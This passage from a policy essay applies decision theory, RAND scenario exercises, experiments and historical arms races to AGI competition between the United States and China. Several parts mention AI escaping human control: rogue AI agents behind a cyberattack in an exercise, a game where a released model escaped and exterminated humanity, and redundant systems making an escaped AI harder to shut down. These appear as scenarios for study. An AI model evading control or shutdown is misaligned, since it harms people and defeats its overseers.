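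The rule can also be too sensitive to improbable events. Suppose someone adds a one-in-a-million scenario in which only an AGI built in a hurry could stop a pandemic, with payoffs of 20 for accelerating, 5 for hedging and 0 for restraint. The largest regrets become 14, 15 and 20 respectively, so the government accelerates.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can have a similar effect. Suppose a complete halt to AGI research had payoffs of −5, 10 and 0 in the three original scenarios. Its largest regret is 15, so the government rejects it. But the halt raises the best available payoff in the dangerous scenario from 4 to 10, which raises hedging's largest regret to 10. Restraint's largest regret stays at 9, so the government now chooses restraint instead of hedging.

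### When a rival's choice becomes a column

Officials often add "China races" to a list of scenarios. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman do so in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakis, 2026). They describe eight possible worlds by combining three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

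China's answer to the third question depends partly on what the United States does. According to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), China's choices will be a main factor in the risks Washington faces, and Chinese officials will probably see American choices the same way.

The race matrix shows what an analyst misses by ignoring this. At *c* = 3, a country on baseline gets 6 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival accelerates, while a country that accelerates gets 5 and 3 in the same two cases. If the analyst treats the rival's choices as scenarios, accelerating is the better choice under maximin (3 rather than 1), minimax regret (1 rather than 2) and equal probabilities (4 rather than 3.5). If both governments follow this advice, each gets 3, although mutual restraint is also an equilibrium and would give each of them 6. The scenario table leaves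 out any promise, inspection or visible commitment that would make the rival more likely to hold back.

A government using maximin judges each strategy only by its worst case, which is an accelerating rival. Accelerating is the better reply to that rival at any shared cost, so the government would accelerate even if *c* were 100.

A better set of columns describes how the rival would *respond*. Suppose the rival can observe the country's choice before making its own:

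| *c* = 3 | Rival copies | Rival always accelerates | Rival always holds back | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| **Accelerate** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Minimax regret now favors baseline, because the table includes the possibility that restraint would bring restraint in return. Maximin still favors accelerating.

Sullivan and Feldman recognize that American policy can influence which world emerges, at least marginally. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, a crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb. If China is not racing, they see no need for one, but they expect China to start almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. A crash program launched as a precaution against a Chinese race could start that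 race even sooner. Their matrix helps expose what each side of an argument assumes, but an analyst should treat its third question, whether China is racing, as a game to be solved.

### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than three scenarios. Lempert and Popper trace *robust decision making* to work at RAND in the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and the transition of eastern European economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy, especially preparations for the next war rather than the last one.

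In this method a strategy is *robust* if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. It need not be the best strategy in any of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts and officials list the strategies, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the ways in which these might be related.
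2. A computer combines them into hundreds to millions of scenarios. Giving each of the nine payoffs in the first table just five possible values would already produce almost two million tables.
3. The analysts look for a strategy whose regret is small in most of these futures, under several measures of success.
4. The computer searches for futures in which that strategy fails.
5. People revise the strategy, or judge the failures tolerable, and run the search again.

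Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of the fixed strategies they tried, from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust. They then tried strategies that set a milestone and adjusted policy to meet it. After searching for the futures in which those strategies failed, they added a "safety valve". Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) explain in *Shaping the Future* that this ensures emissions fall without the cost becoming too high.

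The AGI table can illustrate such a revision. Hedging has its largest regret, 4, in both near scenarios. Suppose the government hedges at first and, halfway through, tests indicate whether AGI is controllable. The government then accelerates if it is and restrains if it isn't, and its payoff is the average of the payoffs for hedging and for the strategy it switches to. If AGI turns out to be distant, the government keeps hedging. The test result is a *signpost*, an observation that the government has agreed in advance will change its course.

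| Accuracy of the tests | Near and controllable | Near and dangerous | Distant | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, hedge throughout | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 6.2 | −0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 0.6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.7 |

At 60 percent accuracy, the signpost does more harm than good because the government too often accelerates when it is dangerous to do so. At 90 percent, the revised strategy is the best choice under both minimax regret and maximin, which gave different answers for the original three strategies.

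Lempert and colleagues suggest bringing probabilities back at the end of the process, when only a few uncertainties still matter. Analysts then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to reverse the conclusion. The 5/7 threshold is an example: officials need to agree only on whether the chance that AGI is controllable is above about 71 percent, not on the exact chance.

The method's developers acknowledge its limits. It cannot prove that one strategy always beats another, since some futures will remain unexplored. It is also better suited to people who want to limit their losses than to people who regard the present situation as a failure. A government that believes it is about to lose the race permanently might reasonably prefer a gamble that succeeds in a few scenarios.

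Adaptive strategies also have drawbacks. Leaders can use flexibility as an excuse to postpone hard choices. An American plan to slow down whenever tests look alarming would also let China predict when it will have an opening, which is a serious drawback if the game is chicken.

### RAND's eight AGI futures

Someone has to choose the scenarios, and the choice can settle the answer. Leaving one column out of the original AGI table has these effects:

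| Scenario left out | Choice under maximin | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restrain | Hedge |
| Near and controllable | Restrain | Restrain |
| Near and dangerous | Hedge | Accelerate |
| Distant | Restrain | Hedge |

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, offer a ready-made set. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. The result combines two levels of centralization with four geopolitical outcomes:

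| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors develop AGI** | Coalition of democracies leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Cold War 2, for example, China and the United States build roughly equivalent AGI, and the United States loses its clear military and economic edge. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, war ends AGI development.

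Pavel and colleagues picked these futures for their impact, not their likelihood, and say that the set is not exhaustive, so the fact that only two of the eight favor the United States doesn't give it a one-in-four chance of a good result. All eight assume that AGI is possible and would be transformative, so the set contains no equivalent of the "distant" column. Removing that column made no difference in the small table, but leaving it out would matter to an official deciding how much to spend.

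As written, the futures cannot test a strategy, because the columns are outcomes that already include whether a policy succeeds. For example, in the future led by democracies, the United States and its allies restrict access to advanced chips, and China and Russia struggle to keep up as a result. Lempert and colleagues would separate the American policy from the facts that determine whether it works.

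Pavel and colleagues list what each future takes for granted, using *assumption-based planning*, a RAND method for finding the beliefs on which a plan depends. The democratic future depends on allies cooperating on chip controls, people being able to keep AGI under control, and a technical lead bringing geopolitical power. They admit that the last point is unclear, since a fast follower might gain most of the benefits.

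An analyst can add a column for each assumption and work out how chip controls would perform if that assumption were false. For example, if training becomes much cheaper, more countries and companies could build AGI, and the controls would be much less effective.

Sullivan and Feldman do test policies in this way, and chip controls turn out not to be robust. In a race for a superintelligence that is hard to copy, they would tighten the controls as far as they could be enforced. If China had its own supply of suitable chips, the controls would be essentially useless. If AI leveled off and were easy to copy, the controls might even hurt American efforts to spread US technology abroad. Investment in energy, talent and basic research holds up in more of the worlds. As signposts, Sullivan and Feldman suggest tracking the pace of frontier progress, how quickly others replicate new capabilities,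 and changes in Chinese investment.

### Five problems that can arrive together

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, and the engineer Joel Predd take a different approach. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee. AGI might:

- produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a sudden military advantage;
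- shift the balance of national power more broadly, for instance through the economy;
- enable non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction;
- act on its own, outside human control;
- make relations between states unstable, whether or not anyone achieves it.

Mitre argues in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a sensible strategy should not focus on one problem at the expense of the others. A crash program to build AGI makes sense for keeping the American lead, but it might spur China to race, which would increase instability. A moratorium would deal with the problem of AI escaping control, but it could let China or another country pull ahead.

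"Robust" here means acceptable on all five problems, not across scenarios. Only one scenario can occur, so a government receives only one column's payoff, but the five problems can all occur at once and their harms add up. Suppose a crash program scores 8 on the lead and −3 on each of the other four problems, while a slower program scores −4 on the lead and 1 on each of the others. The crash program has the better worst score (−3 rather than −4), but its total is −4 and the slower program's is 0. The five problems therefore work better as measures of success within each scenario than as scenarios.

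The list also does not settle the hardest choice, which is how much instability to accept for a longer lead. Officials still have to make that choice because almost every serious policy helps with one problem and worsens another.

### Assuming the worst

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) is mainly about preparation, although its title sounds like maximin. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take, and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI, to be ready to adapt their plans to such events.

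A government can prepare for the worst without choosing restraint. Suppose emergency plans lower the payoff by half a point in every scenario but add back 3 points if AGI is near and dangerous. A government that hedges and prepares then gets 5.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Its worst payoff, 2.5, is better than restraint's worst payoff with or without the plans, so hedging is now the best choice even under maximin.

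The choice of strategy also depends on which outcome officials consider worst. Someone who fears losing control of AGI looks at the middle column of the original table, where accelerating yields −10. Someone who fears a rival's dominance may think the payoff of 1 for restraint in the first column is too high. If it were −15, restraint would be the worst choice under maximin.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) turns such events into crisis exercises, and each scenario is also a signpost on the path to transformative AI.

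### Resilience and the search for a middle option

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI industry more resilient, develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces, and preserve leaders' options. It aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller adds that most of the argument holds for any advanced AI, whether or not it fits a particular definition of AGI. That robustness is useful because forecasters disagree about definitions as much as dates.

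Rideout is easiest to justify where the main danger is a war started out of fear of falling behind. It is weaker in at least two futures. If the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others permanently, a resilient country that came second might survive the transition but still lose its independence. And if a country's own AI escaped control, well-protected and redundant computing systems might make the AI harder to shut down.

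Other RAND work also favors resilience. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes it as the central aim of policy because experts disagree so strongly about AI's future. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as part of competing well. But resilience requires giving up some speed, and a government cannot determine how much from a general commitment to resilience.

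In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen describes seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each rests on unresolved assumptions and has a characteristic fault. Chessen instead prefers to build up American advantages without committing too early or too late.

Minimax regret tends to favor compromises. If we replace the hedge in the original table with a simple average of accelerating and restraint, the average has payoffs of 5.5, −3 and 2.5. Although it has no special merits, its largest regret is only 7, compared with 9 for restraint and 14 for accelerating. But an average can never have a higher expected value than both of the strategies it combines. An analyst who uses minimax regret should therefore ask whether the middle option offers something of its own, such as better information, or wins only because it lies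 between two extremes.

A compromise may also be worse than the average of the options it falls between. A half-hearted program could lose the lead without making AGI safe. If its payoffs were 2, −6 and 2, its largest regret would be 10, and the government would choose restraint instead.

Keeping options open helps only if the evidence arrives in time. In the signpost example, tests with 90 percent accuracy reduced the largest regret from 4 to 2.7 when they came halfway through. If they came after three quarters of the payoff was settled, the largest regret would fall only to about 3.4, and maximin would again favor restraint.

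## Checking a model against exercises, experiments and history

A model can be mathematically correct and still misdescribe the governments it represents. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when *c* exceeds *g* because of how the game defines those terms, so no evidence could refute it. But a model's assumptions about how leaders behave can be tested. RAND's race model assumes that each country sets its speed by weighing the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks. A government that kept racing mainly because it had already spent the money, or because an election was coming, would count against the model.

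The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma also predict different behavior. A government that is confident its rival has stopped would slow down in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma, so events could contradict an adviser who calls the race a stag hunt.

An experiment can change one condition and hold the others fixed, but its players usually compete for small sums. An exercise can put real officials into a realistic crisis, though they know that nobody will die. Historical cases had real stakes, but researchers can't rerun them with one condition changed, such as a different president during the Cold War.

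### Flood and Dresher's 100 rounds

In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had two people play the first prisoner's dilemma 100 times, with no communication except their choices. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, published the results along with those of other experiments. The payoffs, in cents, appear in Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. Here "defect" means refusing to cooperate:

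| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting is dominant for both players. If they had followed the theory and defected in every round, Row would have earned nothing over the 100 rounds and Column 50 cents. With full cooperation, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents.

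Row was the economist Armen Alchian, and Column was the mathematician John Williams. According to William Poundstone's 1992 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, and these counts match their earnings exactly. According to a story that Econlib (2013) reprinted, the mathematician tried to cooperate first, Alchian took a long time to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

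Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally choose equilibrium strategies and tend to split the difference instead. John Nash objected that the experiment was one long game with 100 moves. He pointed out that a pair of grim triggers, in which each player cooperates only until the other defects, is very nearly an equilibrium of that game. With these payoffs, the most either player could gain by switching strategies is one cent, which Column would get by defecting in the last round. Nash also thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason backward through, so people would behave much as they would in a game with no fixed end. He thought a fair test would rotate the opponents and hide their earlier choices until all the trials were over.

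Roth notes that Flood and Dresher printed this objection but did not change their interpretation. Nash's point also applies to governments. If the United States and China show restraint for several years, they may do so because the payoffs favor restraint or because each fears how the other would respond later. In the second case, restraint could end when AGI seemed close, so a calm period would be weak evidence that the final game is a stag hunt.

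### Later experiments on cooperation and trust

The first follow-up studies disagreed on how much players cooperated. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) discusses experiments that found little cooperation even when the game was repeated. Lave found much more and attributed the difference mainly to technique, because economists and psychologists were interested in different things and set up their experiments differently.

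Modern experiments vary the chance of another round. In Pedro Dal Bó's "Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future" (2005), people cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-shot games and 38 percent of the time when each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another. This supports the central idea of the repeated race, that people restrain themselves more when they expect to meet again. But even then most choices were uncooperative, so showing that restraint is *an* equilibrium does not show that players will choose it.

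Experiments with stag hunts and similar games confirm that outcomes depend heavily on trust. In a 1990 study by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort chosen by anyone in the group. In groups of 14 to 16 people, effort fell toward the lowest level allowed within ten rounds. Of 14 pairs who played together repeatedly, 12 reached the best outcome. An agreement among a dozen AI companies may therefore be harder to sustain than one between two governments, even if all the companies want it to hold.

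Talking can help players coordinate, depending on the payoffs. In a 1992 experiment, Russell Cooper and colleagues used a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did, and the risky choice paid 1,000 points if both players made it and nothing otherwise. When both players could announce their intentions first, they nearly always both made the risky choice.

Announcements by Washington and Beijing can't be assumed to work as well, because a promise of restraint is less believable in the race than in the laboratory, even when the race is a stag hunt. In the experiment, a player who intended to take the safe 800 points gained nothing by misleading the other. But in the race matrix, a country that plans to accelerate does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint falsely.

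### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND uses its Day After AGI exercises to explore what officials would do in an AI crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants. In the usual version, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee (the senior officials who advise the president), and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then learn how the crisis develops. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year.

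*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to the race matrix, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that China had launched a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support.

The players' advice depended on their beliefs about the prize and the danger. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The race matrix would predict this split among people with different estimates of *A* − *B* and *c*. This is only modest support for the model, because RAND produced both the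 model and the exercise, and the scenario framed the problem as a race.

The players' uncertainty is more informative. They could not decide whether the company's claim was true, how long they had to respond, or whether coming first would bring a lasting advantage. The matrix gives both countries these answers in advance. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker that can act at once, but players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended responses that would require bypassing normal government procedures.

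#### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a different crisis. A huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

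In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

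In models of preventive attack, the main uncertainty is usually how close a known rival is to a breakthrough. In the exercise, the suspected enemy might also be the partner the government most needs. Suppose the government loses 40 points if it mobilizes against an innocent China and 20 if it cooperates with a guilty one. It should mobilize only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China is responsible. Better evidence of who was responsible would therefore be valuable even if it revealed nothing about China's progress toward AGI. The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

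Other scenarios in the series cover different factors that models omit. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. In the seven games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploited American anger about AI, including anger over lost jobs, before physical attacks on AI infrastructure began. Players concluded that hostile messages worked because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. A rival could therefore slow a country by turning its citizens against AI, an effect that a model can capture only if it includes citizens.

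#### Breakwater and Intelligence Rising

RAND is also developing Breakwater, a game about preventive action in which competitors may use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival's AI program. RAND is using it to study when competitors would do so, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), which introduces the game, presents the findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are not yet evidence that a preventive attack is likely or unlikely.

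Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams representing governments and companies compete to develop powerful AI. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that cyberattacks and espionage were common, cooperation was difficult, and there was often more than one winner. The last observation counts against the assumption that exactly one country reaches AGI. But the facilitators relied on their own accounts of the games, so vivid games may have influenced their conclusions more than ordinary ones.

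TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris with 12 players. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Midway through the game, no team was spending anything on safety research. When the game reached 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped control and exterminated humanity.

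The game's rules assume that powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous, so the ending cannot confirm either belief. The players' neglect of safety is more interesting because they chose it, although the rules made speed valuable. The designers call the game a flawed way to predict the future. Its moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong, and a game can do that without being accurate.

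### Why players' choices are not probabilities

If three of four groups in an exercise recommend a military response, that does not mean the chance of a military response is 75 percent.

The exercise begins with the crisis under way. If such a crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening, then a 75 percent chance of a military response in that crisis means a 1.5 percent chance overall. The exercise provides no evidence about how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided that it would happen.

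Four runs are also very few. Even if all four groups made the same choice and were a random sample of the groups that might face the crisis, the true share of groups that would make that choice could be as low as 47 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With ten unanimous groups, it could still be as low as 74 percent.

The participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency were not a random sample. Of the 50, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options as they went along, to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible in an exercise meant to discover what officials would need, but it means the runs are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

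Who plays the rival may matter even more. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports on a Taiwan Strait game in which a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. The team backed down against the human council, which seemed more willing to act aggressively, but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI council, which had signaled that it wanted to minimize confrontation. Americans played the Chinese team, so the result may show what Americans think China would do rather than whether firmness deters China. This problem is known as *mirror imaging*.

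Some games can test a hypothesis. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes games that teach from games that answer a question. The second kind includes exploratory games about a new problem and games that researchers run many times to draw inferences. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomized trial in 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of military AI. These differences had no observable effect on strategy.

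That result is a reason for caution about models in which information about a rival's capability makes a large difference. It does not refute them, since the crisis was not a race to build AGI and a small trial can miss a moderate effect. Still, a randomized game can produce a result that its designers did not expect, while in an exploratory exercise almost any discussion counts as an insight.

### The American bomb after Germany gave up

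The United States began its atomic bomb program largely out of fear that Germany would get there first. But by the summer of 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a small research effort. The US Army took over the American program that same summer and began to expand it enormously, and the United States spent most of the race competing against a rival that had dropped out.

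Misperception explains the American effort until November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. If the race was a simple stag hunt, the United States should have slowed down after that, but it did not. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for reasons of conscience, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

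One possible reason is that accelerating was dominant. Another is that the game had more players, since the United States was still fighting Japan and was already thinking about the Soviet Union. A third is that domestic politics favored finishing the project. It had cost almost $2 billion, mostly without Congress's knowledge, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring a relentless investigation. In the running example at *c* = 3, a political penalty of more than 1 point for slowing down would keep a country racing after its rival had stopped. The historical record fits all three explanations, so it cannot establish that the race was a prisoner's dilemma.

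### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap of the late 1950s to argue that credible disclosure can calm a race when one side is far ahead. The case looks different when events after 1961 are included.

In October of that year, the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far superior to Soviet ones. Both countries now knew that they were far apart, and the model predicts that both would then compete less. Instead, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which the laggard becomes desperate, better than the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which it becomes discouraged. The case can therefore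 support either model, depending on the year in which the analyst ends it.

John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Air Force used it to argue for more missiles. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but revealing the photographs would have exposed the flights. Different parts of the government held different estimates of Soviet strength and had reasons to prefer them, whereas a player in a game acts on a single estimate. Frelinger sees a similar danger today, and spoke on RAND's podcast of "self-induced fears about the consequences of AGI".

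Software errors can now cause misperception. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* ("An algorithmic error could start a war") summarizes an article in The National Interest about an incident on September 26, 2026. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned the report was false. Al Bayan adds that the article treats the missile gap as an earlier case of exaggerated fear. The incident shows that a false alarm can lead to military preparations, but one incident cannot show how often this happens, because reports that officials quietly reject rarely become news.

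### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and signed it, but at about the same time began a vast expansion of its own secret program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the violation until 1992.

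The race matrix explains the first part well. At *c* = 1, a state gains by cheating undetected, so a treaty without inspectors should fail. But a stag hunt with too little trust also fits the evidence. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation. We can't tell from the cheating alone whether the Soviet government was greedy or afraid. Reassurance might have helped if it was afraid, while a greedy government would have needed penalties or a high risk of detection.

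The model fits the American response less well. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but did not restart its own offensive program, whereas in the matrix accelerating is always the best response to an accelerating rival. The model could still fit if the United States saw little value in biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, which would make *A* − *B* small. That may well be true, and Nixon's advisers had said something similar. But an analyst who lowers the prize only after seeing that a country held back can make the model fit any outcome.

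### Why three cases are not a test

These historical cases are a biased sample. They are famous because something dramatic happened, and analysts already know how they ended. Races that never started leave few documents and rarely appear in such lists, although they are the most important cases for a theory of restraint to explain.

Successful predictions may be weak evidence for a model if a competing explanation predicts the same thing. Suppose a model gives each of three arms races an 80 percent chance of happening, and the simpler theory that great powers always arm gives each a 70 percent chance. If an analyst initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right, three correct predictions raise confidence in the model only from 50 to 60 percent. If the analyst picked those three cases out of 20 because they fit the model, confidence in it should hardly rise at all.

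For a better test, researchers would list every case that meets a definition, including those where no race happened. They would estimate the payoffs from what leaders believed at the time, before checking what those leaders did, and would compare the model's predictions with those of a simpler rule. Even then, most of the cases would involve weapons that governments built, tested and counted. AGI might be a product that private companies sell, or a system that acts on its own, and no past race involved either.

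### Questions for anyone handed such an analysis

1. *What observation would have counted against the model, and did the analysts specify it in advance?* One can explain American restraint on biological weapons by lowering the prize after the event.
2. *What would the advice be if the rival had already stopped?* The United States expanded its bomb program just as Germany was giving up.
3. *Who inside each country would lose by slowing down?* A secret $2 billion project and the politics of the missile gap both encouraged governments to continue.
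4. *Would the agreement survive a member that signed it intending to cheat, and one that merely feared the others were cheating?* The Soviet violation fits both motives.
5. *Does an equilibrium in the model also describe what people do?* In Dal Bó's experiment, most choices were uncooperative even when the game was likely to continue.
6. *Who played the rival, and which results did the rules produce?* Americans played China in the Taiwan game, and the rules of Intelligence Rising made powerful AI dangerous.
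7. *Does any percentage come from counting players' choices?* If so, it leaves out the chance of the crisis itself and may rest on four or six runs.
8. *When does each historical case begin and end?* The missile gap supports disclosure if the story stops in 1961, and gives a reason for caution if it continues to Cuba.
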